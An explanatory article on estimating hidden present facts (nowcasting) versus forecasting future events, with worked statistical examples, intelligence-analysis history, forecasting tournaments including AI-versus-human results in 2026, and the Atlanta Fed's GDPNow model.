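# Predicting the present: inferring hidden activity that is already underway, and how this differs from forecasting

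## Two kinds of prediction

A prediction is a claim made before anyone can check it. Most people use the word for future events, such as an election result or the start of a war, but much of what economists, epidemiologists and intelligence analysts predict concerns the present or the recent past. An economist estimates this quarter's output before the statistics office has added it up. An analyst estimates how many warheads a foreign government holds. The answers to these questions already exist, but the predictor cannot see them. Both kinds of prediction produce a probability or a number with a margin of error, but they differ in how much extra evidence can help and in whether anyone will ever be able to check the answer.

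Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, drew this distinction in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), an essay for fellow intelligence officers. He describes an officer reporting on a photo reconnaissance flight over a country that Kent calls "the Blanks". The officer says that the country has a new airfield, whose longest runway is 10,000 feet. The officer then says that it is almost certainly a military airfield. Finally, the officer says that the terrain would let the Blanks lengthen the runways and make the field part of their system of strategic bases, and that sooner or later they probably will.

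The airfield's existence is close to plain fact, because the camera recorded it. Its military purpose is a judgment based on circumstantial evidence. Every aircraft on the field is military, many of them sit in protected bays, and the support area resembles those of known military fields. Kent reckons that this evidence makes the judgment about 90% certain. There is almost no evidence, direct or indirect, about whether the Blanks will lengthen the runways, and they may not have decided yet.

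The two judgments differ in whether there is already a fact for further evidence to reveal, not in how confident the analyst is. An analyst could easily be 95% sure that the Blanks will resurface a runway within ten years and only 60% sure what the airfield is for today. Another flight or a defector could reveal the airfield's current purpose, but no number of flights can reveal a decision that nobody has made.

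Sometimes the estimator cannot tell which of the two situations applies. In March 1951 a US National Intelligence Estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Kent had in mind odds of 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, while colleagues who had approved the same sentence ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. No attack came, and Kent could not say afterwards whether Moscow had been hiding a decision from the drafters or had not yet decided. An analyst can estimate separately whether Moscow has decided and whether an attack will follow. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that Moscow has already decided to attack, and that an attack is 90% likely if it has and 10% likely if it has not. The overall probability is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 34%. A perfect spy in the Kremlin could move that figure to 90% or 10%, but not to 100% or 0%, because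 the remaining uncertainty concerns things that have not happened.

Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, draws a similar distinction between puzzles and mysteries in *Risks and Riddles*, published in Smithsonian magazine. A puzzle has an answer, even if nobody on the asking side knows it. How many missiles the Soviet Union had, and how far they could fly, were puzzles. A mystery has no answer yet, because the answer depends on future interactions among many factors. More information helps with a puzzle, which is why the United States spent billions of dollars on satellites to count Soviet warheads. With a mystery, there is often too much information already, and the task is to decide which factors matter.

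This is close to Kent's distinction, but not the same. Treverton counts the plan for the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a mystery until the hijackers boarded their aircraft, because the clues were buried among too many other threats. Yet the plan existed for some time before that day, so the question of whether one was under way had an answer, however noisy the evidence. Only its success was still open. The mystery label describes how hard the problem felt to the people working on it. For choosing a method, it is more useful to ask whether the activity had already begun.

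A *forecast* is a probability or estimate about something that has not yet happened. A *nowcast* is an estimate of something that is already the case, or has just happened, but that the estimator does not yet know. Matthew Salganik explains in Bit by Bit's *Forecasting and nowcasting* that the term combines "now" and "forecasting", and says that predicting the present is easier than predicting the future. Different fields use the word a little differently. Weather forecasters mean an estimate of rain or wind over a very short period, and economists mostly mean an estimate of growth in the current quarter. Wilsens, Antonio and Claeskens (2025), in *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting*, use it for events that have occurred but that nobody has yet observed or reported. The definition above also covers secrets, such as the purpose of Kent's airfield.

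### What better measurement can do

A simple model shows how much the two problems differ. Suppose a hidden quantity takes a random step up or down in each period, with an average of zero and a variance of 1. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a typical step is about one unit.) An instrument gives one reading per period, and each reading has its own random error, also with variance 1. Statisticians call this a random walk plus noise. It is the simplest case for the Kalman filter, a procedure that revises a running estimate each time a new reading comes in. *State Space Models*, a set of lecture slides on the statistics of time series, separates three tasks. Filtering, an older name for nowcasting, means estimating the present value from the readings so far. Prediction means estimating future values, and smoothing means estimating a past value with the help of later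 readings.

Once the instrument has run for long enough, the error variance of the best estimate of the present value settles at a constant, P. In each period the quantity takes an unseen step with variance 1, which raises the error variance of the old estimate to P + 1. A new reading then arrives, with error variance 1. The best combination of two independent estimates gives more weight to the more precise one, and its variance is the product of the two variances divided by their sum, here (P + 1)/(P + 2). Since P has settled, this must equal P, so P² + P − 1 = 0 and P = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

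The next value is a different matter. The best guess at it is the same number as the best guess at the present value, but its error variance is 1.618, because the step still to come adds a full 1. The general formula in Shephard (2013), in *Martingale unobserved component models*, gives the same result. If q is the variance of the steps divided by the variance of the reading errors, the error variance for the next value settles at (q + √(q² + 4q))/2 times the variance of the reading errors, which is 1.618 when q is 1. (These are the golden ratio and its reciprocal. Byström, Lystad and Nyman (2010), in *Using Generalized Fibonacci Sequences for Solving the One-Dimensional LQR Problem*, credit Benavoli and colleagues with spotting the connection.)

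Now improve the instrument. The steps keep their variance of 1 throughout, and the table gives the error variance of the best estimate.

| Error variance of each reading | Present value | Next period's value | Value ten periods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.562 | 2.562 | 11.562 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 1.618 | 10.618 |
| 0.25 | 0.207 | 1.207 | 10.207 |
| 0 (perfect) | 0 | 1 | 10 |

A perfect instrument removes all the error from the nowcast, but the forecast for the next period still has an error variance of 1. Replacing the worst instrument in the table with a perfect one reduces the error variance by about 60% for the next period, but by only about a seventh for ten periods ahead.

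The model understates what forecasters can do because it makes the steps wholly unpredictable, while real steps often have causes that are already in place. A government that will open a factory next year has usually signed the contracts this year, and whoever finds the contracts can forecast the opening. Many forecasts are therefore partly nowcasts of preparations, and better observation improves that part.

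In the model, each estimate is a weighted average of all the readings so far, and older readings count for less. With both variances at 1, the latest reading gets a weight of 0.618, and the three before it get 0.236, 0.090 and about 0.03. Treverton writes that a missing piece of a puzzle usually keeps its value from one day to the next. That holds for something that doesn't change, like the range of a missile already in service. The size of a growing or shrinking stockpile is also a puzzle, but last year's photograph of it loses value as the stockpile changes.

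As later readings come in, the error variance for a past value in this model falls from 0.618 to 0.447, but no further. If all the readings are noisy, nobody ever learns the exact value, even for a period long past.

Suppose instead that the readings stop. After ten periods without one, the error variance for the present value is 10.618, the same as for a ten-period forecast made on the day of the last reading. *State Space Models* shows this effect by running the filter on the yearly flow of the Nile at Aswan from 1871 to 1970, with the readings for 1891 to 1920 and 1941 to 1950 removed. Across each gap the estimate stays flat while its margin of error widens. The longer gap also covers the building of a dam from 1898, and according to the slides, a break of that kind can make the error large when it falls where there are no data. Similarly, if an analyst last had a good look at a weapons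 programme eight years ago, an estimate of its present state is in effect an eight-year forecast. Unlike a real forecaster, though, the analyst could bring the error back down with a single good look.

### Delay and concealment

Present facts can be hidden for two reasons. A fact is *hidden by delay* if it is unknown only because the data have not arrived yet. Someone will publish it, and the estimator is trying to work it out before then. A fact is *hidden by concealment* if someone is keeping it secret, in which case it may never come out.

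Influenza is a standard example of delayed data. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collect reports from selected doctors around the country, but cleaning and processing them takes time, so the published figure describes flu levels two weeks earlier. *Bit by Bit* points out that health officials in an epidemic want to know how much flu there is now, and researchers have tried to estimate this from faster data such as search-engine queries. Anything observable that tends to change with the hidden activity is an *indicator*.

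The simplest correction for delay uses no indicator. Suppose 600 reports have arrived of infections from last week. For earlier weeks, whose reports are now complete, 60% had arrived by the same stage. The expected total is then 600 / 0.6 = 1,000, so 400 more reports are still expected.

If the 60% is exactly right and each report arrives early or late independently of the others, the estimate of 1,000 has a standard error of about 26 from chance alone. An error in the 60% can matter much more. If a holiday has slowed the clinics and only half the reports are in, the true total is 1,200. If new software has sped them up and 70% are in, it is 857. Both kinds of error are larger earlier on. With 50 reports in hand and a usual share of 5%, the estimate is again 1,000, but the standard error is about 138, and if the true share is 4%, the total is 1,250.

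Insurers have long faced this problem because they must set money aside for accidents that have happened but that customers haven't yet reported. Their traditional tool, the chain ladder method, applies the same correction in stages. If 30% of claims have typically arrived in the first month, 60% by the end of the second and all by the end of the third, the count doubles from the first month to the second and grows by a factor of 1.67 from the second to the third. An insurer with 300 claims after one month multiplies by both factors and sets aside money for 1,000 claims.

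A single set of shares is crude, since delays vary by region and around weekends and holidays. Wilsens and colleagues therefore jointly estimate both how many events happen in each place and period and how likely each length of delay is. Their procedure fills in the missing reports with their expected numbers, fits a model to the completed table, uses the new fit to fill in the missing reports again, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much. They tried several kinds of statistical model, and a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees worked best on the reporting of Covid-19 cases in Argentina.

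Their model assumes that every report arrives within some maximum delay. This is roughly true for disease reports and car accidents, and the approach depends on it, because the estimator calculates the shares from past periods whose reports have all arrived.

When activity is concealed, its total can still be calculated by dividing the number of cases found by the *detection rate*, the share of the activity that observers have found. If customs officers have found 600 smuggled items and their detection rate is 60%, then there were 1,000. But the detection rate is hard to establish, because smugglers don't all eventually come forward, so no earlier month has a complete count to compare against. If we know only that officers catch between 10% and 60% of smuggled items, the total is between 1,000 and 6,000, and counting the 600 more carefully doesn't narrow that range.

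People who hide an activity also react to detection, which doesn't happen when a report is merely late. A smuggler who learns that officers are opening one kind of crate will use another, so the detection rate falls and earlier estimates of it become too high. Kent wrote that the things an analyst most wants to know about a rival are "the secrets of state he guards most jealously". The most important questions therefore tend to have the least evidence.

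Secrecy also makes it harder to learn from past estimates. A prediction's *resolution* is the moment when the true answer becomes known, so that someone can score the prediction. Nowcasts of something hidden by delay resolve every month or quarter, so the people making them can find out, for instance, that their estimates run too high. Forecasts also resolve, once the event has or has not happened. Estimates of secrets resolve when a regime falls or an archive opens, if at all. That makes it hard to establish an analyst's *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the stated things turn out true.

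### When a search finds nothing

Evidence about hidden activity often comes from a search that found nothing, as when inspectors see nothing unusual or a satellite photographs an empty field. The weight of such evidence can be calculated with Bayes' rule, and it depends on how likely the search was to detect the activity if it was there.

Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a country has a secret site in a certain province. This is the *prior*, the probability they give to the claim before counting the new evidence. Inspectors then search the province with methods that find 70% of real sites, and they find nothing. Out of 100 provinces like this one, 20 would have a site, and inspectors would find 14 of those sites and miss 6. They would also find nothing in the 80 provinces without a site. In total, 86 searches would find nothing, and 6 of those would be in provinces that have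 a site. The probability has therefore fallen from 20% to 6/86, or about 7%.

If the inspectors use a poorer method that finds only 10% of real sites, they miss 18 of the 20 and get 98 blanks in all. A blank result then lowers the probability that a site is real only from 20% to 18/98, or about 18%. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore nearly right for a poor search, though it is wrong for a thorough one.

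The same calculation is quicker using odds. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A search that finds nothing has a probability of 0.3 if there is a site and 1 if there is none, so the ratio is 0.3. Multiplying the prior odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25, by this ratio gives odds of 0.075, which is a probability of about 7%. The ratio for the poorer search is 0.9, so it would take about eleven independent searches of that quality to match the good one.

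Independence is a strong assumption, though. If two independent searches that each find 70% of sites both find nothing, the probability falls from 20% to about 2%. But if the second team repeats the first team's methods, and those methods cannot detect the site, the second search adds no information and the probability stays at 7%. Ten inspections, each announced a week ahead, may provide little more evidence than one.

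The detection rate is often a guess, particularly when someone is trying to lower it. Suppose the analysts think it equally likely that their method finds 70% of sites and that the other side has learned to evade it, so that it finds only 10%. The chance of missing a real site is then the average of 0.3 and 0.9, or 0.6, and the probability that a site is there after a search finds nothing is 13%.

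An empty search cannot count as evidence for a hidden site unless the search is more likely to come up empty where there is a site than where there is none. A search that could never find anything has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the probability at 20%, and any search with some chance of success lowers it. An analyst who thinks the other side is good at hiding things may therefore say that an empty search means little, but not that it makes the site more likely.

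The example has so far assumed that inspectors never report a site that isn't there. Real inspectors sometimes do, and a judgment that hidden activity exists when it does not is a *false alarm*. Suppose the good search gives a false alarm in 5% of the provinces without a site. Of the 100 provinces, it flags 14 that have a site and 4 that don't, so a positive report raises the probability of a site from 20% to 78%. The poor search flags only 2 that have a site, along with the same number of false alarms, so a positive report raises the probability only to 33%. Treverton notes that doctors do something like this when they start from a patient's history and order tests to refine their first impression. But a doctor can look up how often a test misses the disease, because many patients have taken it and later learned whether they had the disease. Analysts seldom have such a record for secret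 sites, so they have to argue for the detection rate as well as for the prior.

The main methods differ for each kind of problem. To predict events that have not happened, forecasters use base rates (how often similar things have happened before) and pool the judgments of many people, who are scored once the outcome is known. When delay hides a fact, analysts correct for late reports and use statistical models to estimate the final figure from early indicators. When someone is concealing a fact, analysts scale up from the cases observers have caught, compare records that the concealer does not fully control, and apply Bayes' rule to one indicator at a time, including indicators they checked for and did not find.

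## Forecasting tournaments: events that have not happened yet

A forecasting tournament asks many people for probabilities on the same questions about future events and scores their forecasts when each question's deadline passes. A typical question asks whether one country will attack another by a given date. The answer does not exist when people make their forecasts, so nobody is hiding it and no data are late.

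### From a base rate to a forecast

Forecasters usually begin with the base rate in a *reference class*, a set of similar cases. Suppose the question is whether a coalition government will fall within six months, and a quarter of comparable coalitions fall in any given year. The chance of surviving half a year is then the square root of 0.75, or about 87%, so the chance of a fall is about 13%.

The estimate depends heavily on which past cases count as comparable. If 12% of all governments fall in a year but 40% of those with a majority of one or two seats do, the estimated chance that a government with such a small majority falls within six months could be 6% or 23%. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suggests looking at several reference classes. For a new company, these might be all startups, all new businesses, startups founded by the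 founder's friends, and the founder's own record. Sempere would then add the "inside view" by splitting the path to success into steps and giving each a probability.

Forecasters adjust the base rate for the particular case and update the forecast as news arrives. Suppose the smallest party in the coalition has threatened to leave, and such threats are three times as common in governments that fall within six months as in those that survive. Multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio raises the forecast from 13% to 32%. If the party then votes for the budget, and such votes are only 0.4 times as common in governments about to fall, the forecast drops to 16%. The base rate also falls as time passes without a collapse. If the government is still standing after three months, the base rate for the remaining three months is only 7%.

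### Scoring and averaging

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

Exaggerating or hedging worsens a forecaster's expected score. Someone who believes that an event is 80% likely, and says so, expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Announcing 100% or 60% instead would raise the expected score to 0.20. If the event really does have an 80% chance, and nothing yet in the world settles it, no amount of skill can bring the expected score below 0.16.

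Calibration is only part of accuracy. Suppose it rains on 30 of 90 days. One forecaster gives a 33% chance of rain every morning. Another gives 80% on 30 mornings, and it rains on 24 of those days. This forecaster gives 10% on the other 60 mornings, and it rains on 6 of those days. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.22 and the second 0.11, where lower is better, because only the second can tell wet days from dry ones, an ability statisticians call *discrimination*.

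The Brier score also shows why averaging several people's forecasts helps. Suppose three forecasters give an event 60%, 70% and 95%, and it happens. Their scores are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.0025, which average 0.084. The average of their forecasts is 75%, which scores 0.0625. The difference equals the variance of the three forecasts, and this holds for any group and any question. An averaged forecast therefore never scores worse than its members do on average, though it may score worse than the best of them, and it gains nothing if everyone makes the same mistake.

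An average forecast can also be too close to 50%. If two people start from even odds and each finds a separate piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, each will say 75%, but someone who had both pieces would say 90%. Tournament teams therefore often move the average further from 50%.

### The IARPA tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock did much to encourage interest in scoring political forecasts. In the 1980s, he noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going and what would come next (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He spent years collecting experts' predictions and found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years out.

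From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament between university-led teams. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the University of Pennsylvania's team, which recruited volunteers over the internet and won. In *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, Tetlock and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events in the tournament's first two years. The volunteers were above average in intelligence and political knowledge. Those who did well in one period tended to do well in the next, which would not happen if success were mostly luck.

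In experiments, the team assigned some volunteers to work in groups and some to take training in probabilistic reasoning. Groups that shared information and discussed their reasons did about 10% better than people working alone, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds*, and the training also helped. People who frequently revised their forecasts scored better, though this is only a correlation, and keen forecasters may both revise more and know more.

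Accuracy improved as the event came closer, as expected when forecasters have more news and less time remains for surprises. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report in their book *Superforecasting* (2015) that the best 2% or so of participants, whom the team called superforecasters, did better 300 days ahead than ordinary participants did 100 days ahead. Most questions closed within a year, so the tournament provides little evidence about forecasts over longer periods.

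The tournament data also bear on an old argument about whether analysts should state probabilities as numbers. *Value of Precision* (2017) begins with the plan for the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The military's assessors gave it about a 30% chance of success, but the Joint Chiefs told President Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance", which he took as favourable. The paper reports that rounding more than 880,000 tournament forecasts to categories as coarse as the usual verbal ones made them less accurate, so the forecasters' finer distinctions were informative.

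### Scoring working analysts

Tournament organisers write questions they can score, but intelligence analysts write for ministers and officials, and their agencies seldom record how the forecasts turned out. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, built such a record for 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat between March 2005 and December 2011. The forecasts could be scored because the analysts had given numerical probabilities in internal drafts, which they removed from the finished reports. Two experts from outside the division judged what had happened.

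The mean Brier score of the 1,514 forecasts was 0.074, and 94% of them were on the right side of 50%. Giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that occurred, would have scored 0.240. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, because events they called likely happened more often than they predicted and events they called unlikely happened less often. On average, their probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 12.7 percentage points.

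Mandel and Barnes then corrected the forecasts after the fact by raising the odds to a power. A power of 2.2 worked best, turning odds of 3 to 1 (75%) into about 11 to 1 (92%) and cutting the average gap to 4.2 points. They chose the power using the same forecasts they corrected, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new ones. They warn other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own record. In their later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), 2,013 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely" were again well calibrated but underconfident.

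The Canadian analysts' forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, against about 20% for the best of Tetlock's experts, but the two groups answered different questions. The Canadian analysts chose what to forecast, and both forecasts that Mandel and Barnes print as examples are of no change: neither of two countries will decide on an offensive war within six months, and distrust will keep a country and a group from a closer alliance. Someone who always predicted no change might have done well on questions like these. The 0.240 figure doesn't rule that out, because it is the score of a forecaster who cannot tell one question from another.

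### People and machines in 2026

AI systems have now caught up with the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. Metaculus, a website that hosts and scores forecasting questions, runs regular contests between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat the ten-bot team by 0.26 points per question, on a scale where 0 is a tie. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

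Four individual professionals still beat every bot. Wilson's results also show a limit to averaging. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the team of the ten best bots did.

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. An AI won the cup for the first time that summer, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part in who comes first. The makeup of the top ten is less affected by luck, and bots held half of those places in late August, as de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

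A separate comparison gave a similar result. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters on its benchmark. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* cautions that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result, replied in *Not So Fast* that Metaculus's quarterly questions are all short-term, which limits the conclusions they support.

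### Longer horizons

Forecasts about AI show how wrong a whole field of forecasters can be when a trend changes. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of such forecasts with events. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was bolder than most, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

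The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to a Millennium Prize problem. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that even that summer, forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one within the year.

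Todd's examples are not independent. Benchmark scores, revenue and mathematical results all depend on how quickly AI improves, so a single wrong assumption could produce most of the misses, and averaging would not remove the error. Todd attributes his own errors to the difficulty of choosing which past period to extrapolate from. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older trend, and his forecasts often fell between the two. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output and employment.

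Long horizons also slow down learning, because a forecaster who makes ten-year predictions has to wait ten years to discover a bad habit. Sempere points out that rare events create a similar problem. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. In a year without one, a forecaster who says 2% scores 0.0004 and one who says 0% scores a perfect 0, so the worse forecaster looks better, typically for decades. Even after 50 years with one catastrophe, their average scores are nearly equal, at 0.0196 and 0.0200. A low score is therefore weak evidence of skill where change is rare. Sempere cites a 2023 study in which experts scored 0.07 on slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead, but that figure means little without a comparison to the score for predicting no change.

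### Questions that nobody can score

All of these results depend on finding out what happened, and concealed facts often never come to light. Of the 3,881 judgments that Mandel and Barnes examined in the Canadian reports, a quarter were explanations, such as the probable cause of a past or continuing event. These are the closest thing in the reports to nowcasts of hidden facts, but the analysts attached no probabilities to them, so nobody could score them. About a fifth of the forecasts with numerical probabilities also had no clear yes-or-no outcome, because the forecast was too vague or the later evidence too mixed. Giving partial credit for these raised the mean Brier score from 0.074 to 0.090.

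Barnett's *When will OpenAI unveil their secret AI project?* (2020), posted on Metaculus in April 2020, drew 90 forecasters, whose combined estimate was 11 June 2021. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous in May 2022, so the result did not show who had been right. The question was worded as a forecast of an announcement, but answering it required a fact about the present that only insiders had, namely what the project was. Outsiders could not tell which of the company's later releases, if any, had been the secret project.

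Organisers can ask about something observable instead, such as whether inspectors will report a secret weapons site within a year. But this mostly tests a different belief from whether the site exists. Suppose one analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that the site exists and another thinks 20%, and both think that inspectors would find a real site within the year 10% of the time. They should forecast 6% and 2%. If inspectors report nothing, by far the most likely result, the analysts' squared errors are 0.0036 and 0.0004. Their large disagreement about the site produces only a tiny difference in score, which favours the sceptic even if the site exists. Betting markets have the same limitation, because they can pay out only on events that people can observe.

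Analysts could also practise on cases where someone knows the truth. The Forecasting Research Institute is doing this for questions about cause and effect, which also can't be settled by waiting. Alexander describes its experiments with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what follows. Analysts could likewise practise on secrets that have since come out, using the evidence available at the time. They would have to avoid cases whose answers they already knew. Secrets that came out may also have been easier to detect than those that never did.

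## US economic growth in the current quarter

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a given period. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) calculates it every quarter and usually publishes its first figure about a month after the quarter ends. The figure takes this long because the BEA builds it from monthly reports on shop sales, construction, factory shipments, trade and jobs, which other agencies take weeks to collect. Some income never reaches the statistics because people don't declare it. The first figure rests partly on assumptions about missing data, so the BEA publishes two more estimates over the next two months. For January to March 2026, the three estimates came out on 30 April, 28 May and 25 June.

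An estimate of growth made during the quarter is partly a forecast. When the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta published its first estimate of growth for April to June on 30 April 2026, May and June had not happened yet. By July the quarter was over, and the bank's updated estimate was purely a nowcast.

The BEA reports growth at annual rates, meaning how much output would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year. An annual rate of 1.4% is about 0.35% in the quarter itself. An error of one percentage point in a nowcast of the annual rate is therefore an error of about a quarter of 1% in the quarter's output.

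### From monthly reports to one number

Pat Higgins, an economist at the Atlanta Fed, developed GDPNow, the bank's running estimate, in 2011, and the bank has published it since 2014. According to the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026), the model imitates the BEA's procedure. It estimates 13 components of GDP separately and adds them up, and nobody adjusts the result by hand.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that monthly spending on housebuilding, after inflation, averaged 100 last quarter. The Census Bureau has reported 101 for the first month of this quarter and 102 for the second, but hasn't yet published the third. GDPNow fills the gap with a statistical prediction, say 102.5, which makes the quarter's average 101.83 and its growth 1.83%. A *bridge equation*, which is a regression fitted to past quarters, then converts growth in the monthly data into growth in the matching component of GDP.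 If the equation is 0.1% plus 0.9 times the growth in spending, the estimated growth in housebuilding is 1.75%.

The model also makes a second estimate from the quarterly history of the components alone, and takes a weighted average of the two. If the second estimate is 0.9% and gets 30% of the weight, the average is 1.5%, or 6.1% at an annual rate. If housebuilding makes up 4% of the economy, it would then add about 0.24 points to GDP growth. If the missing month had been 100 instead of 102.5, housebuilding would have added only 0.16 points.

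To predict missing months, the model condenses 126 monthly series into one index of the general state of the economy, called a *factor*. It treats each series as a multiple of the factor plus its own noise, and predicts a missing month from that series' recent growth and the factor. The Atlanta Fed's *Adjustments for Gold Imports and Exports in Standard GDPNow Model* (2025) gives the equations. A survey of manufacturers comes out at the start of each month, so the model can begin estimating the factor well before most official data arrive.

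The filled-in months can change the total a lot. On 1 December 2026, the manufacturing survey and a construction report raised the estimate of fourth-quarter growth from 1.9% to 3.1%. By 4 December, car sales, a survey of service firms and the monthly jobs report had lowered it to 1.8%. The table sorts the components into eight groups and shows how many percentage points each added to growth, as estimated by the Atlanta Fed (2026) on two dates.

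| Component, fourth quarter of 2026 | 29 October | 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | 1.79 | 1.38 |
| Business equipment | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Software, research and other intellectual property | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Business buildings | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Housing | −0.18 | −0.27 |
| Government | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Exports minus imports | −0.41 | −1.95 |
| Change in firms' stocks of goods | 0.59 | 0.44 |
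| **GDP growth** | **3.2** | **1.8** |

Trade made the biggest difference. GDP measures what a country produces, but statisticians calculate it mainly by adding up what people and firms buy. Some of those purchases are foreign goods, so they subtract imports. If someone buys an imported bicycle for $1,000, consumer spending rises by $1,000, imports rise by $1,000 and GDP doesn't change. Trade data released on 27 November raised the model's estimate of import growth from 8% to 19%. That took 1.4 points off its estimate of GDP growth, while the estimate for business equipment, some of it presumably imported, rose by only half a point.

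### A single common movement

Domenico Giannone, Lucrezia Reichlin and David Small published a different approach in 2008, using a *dynamic factor model*. The model treats many monthly series as noisy readings of one or a few hidden factors behind their common movement, and updates those factors with a Kalman filter whenever a release arrives. It estimates GDP growth directly from the factors instead of adding up GDP's components. The New York Fed's nowcast comes from a model of this family. GDPNow borrows most of its procedure for estimating its factor from the 2008 paper, but uses the factor only to fill in missing months.

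A single strange number affects a factor model much less than a model that adds up GDP components. Suppose the factor has a variance of 1, and each of 126 series equals the factor plus noise with a variance of 1. If one series reads 10 and all the others read 0, the best estimate of the factor is 10/127, or about 0.08, because the model treats almost the whole reading as noise. In a model that adds up components, a strange import figure enters the GDP estimate at close to its full accounting weight.

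That makes the factor model safer when the unusual number is misleading, but worse when output in one sector has really jumped or collapsed. The model also doesn't show which part of the economy is growing, and it relies on economic indicators continuing to move together as they did in the past. The New York Fed stopped publishing its nowcast in September 2021 because of difficulties the pandemic had caused, and resumed two years later with a revised version.

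### How far off the estimates are

GDPNow's last estimate before each release missed the first official figure by an average of 0.77 percentage points between 2011 and mid-2025. The root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight, was 1.17 points. Both figures include the pandemic. The Atlanta Fed (2025) calculated an average miss of 0.51 points for 2014 to 2019 and 0.65 points for 2021 to early 2025.

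Earlier estimates are less accurate, with an average miss of 1.2 percentage points about a month before a release, according to the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics. Accuracy has also fallen since the pandemic, and estimates made 20 days ahead are now about as good as those made 80 days ahead used to be. In spring 2025, when GDPNow was a little above 2%, the bank estimated that a 70% interval around figures produced that early included both a contraction and fairly strong growth.

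GDPNow's estimates don't always improve in the last few weeks before the official release. The Atlanta Fed's *Current and Past GDPNow Commentaries* (2026) record every change in the estimate. For the four quarters from spring 2025 to early 2026, the first estimates missed by 1.3 percentage points on average. Thirty days before the release the misses were 0.1, 0.1, 4.0 and 0.0, and on the last day they were 0.1, 0.8, 1.6 and 0.8. Higgins found something similar for the whole period since 2021. Growth estimates made 20 days ahead were slightly more accurate than the final ones, even though the final estimates of the main components were better, which he attributed to errors in the components cancelling out by luck.

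A year ahead, forecasters know little about a particular quarter beyond the economy's usual pace, so a constant prediction of 2% is a rough stand-in for their forecasts when comparing them with GDPNow. The table shows GDPNow's last estimates beside the first official figures. The estimates for the latest two quarters are approximate and come from Yardeni QuickTakes' *Booming AI Imports Depressing US GDP, Though Not Final Sales* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Horpedahl Puts U.S. Third-Quarter 2026 GDP Growth Near 3.2%* (2026).

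| Quarter | GDPNow's last estimate | First official figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | −2.7 (−1.5 with the gold correction) | −0.3 |
| 2025, second | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 2025, third | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 2025, fourth | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 2026, first | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 2026, second | about 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 2026, third | about 3.2 | 3.4 |

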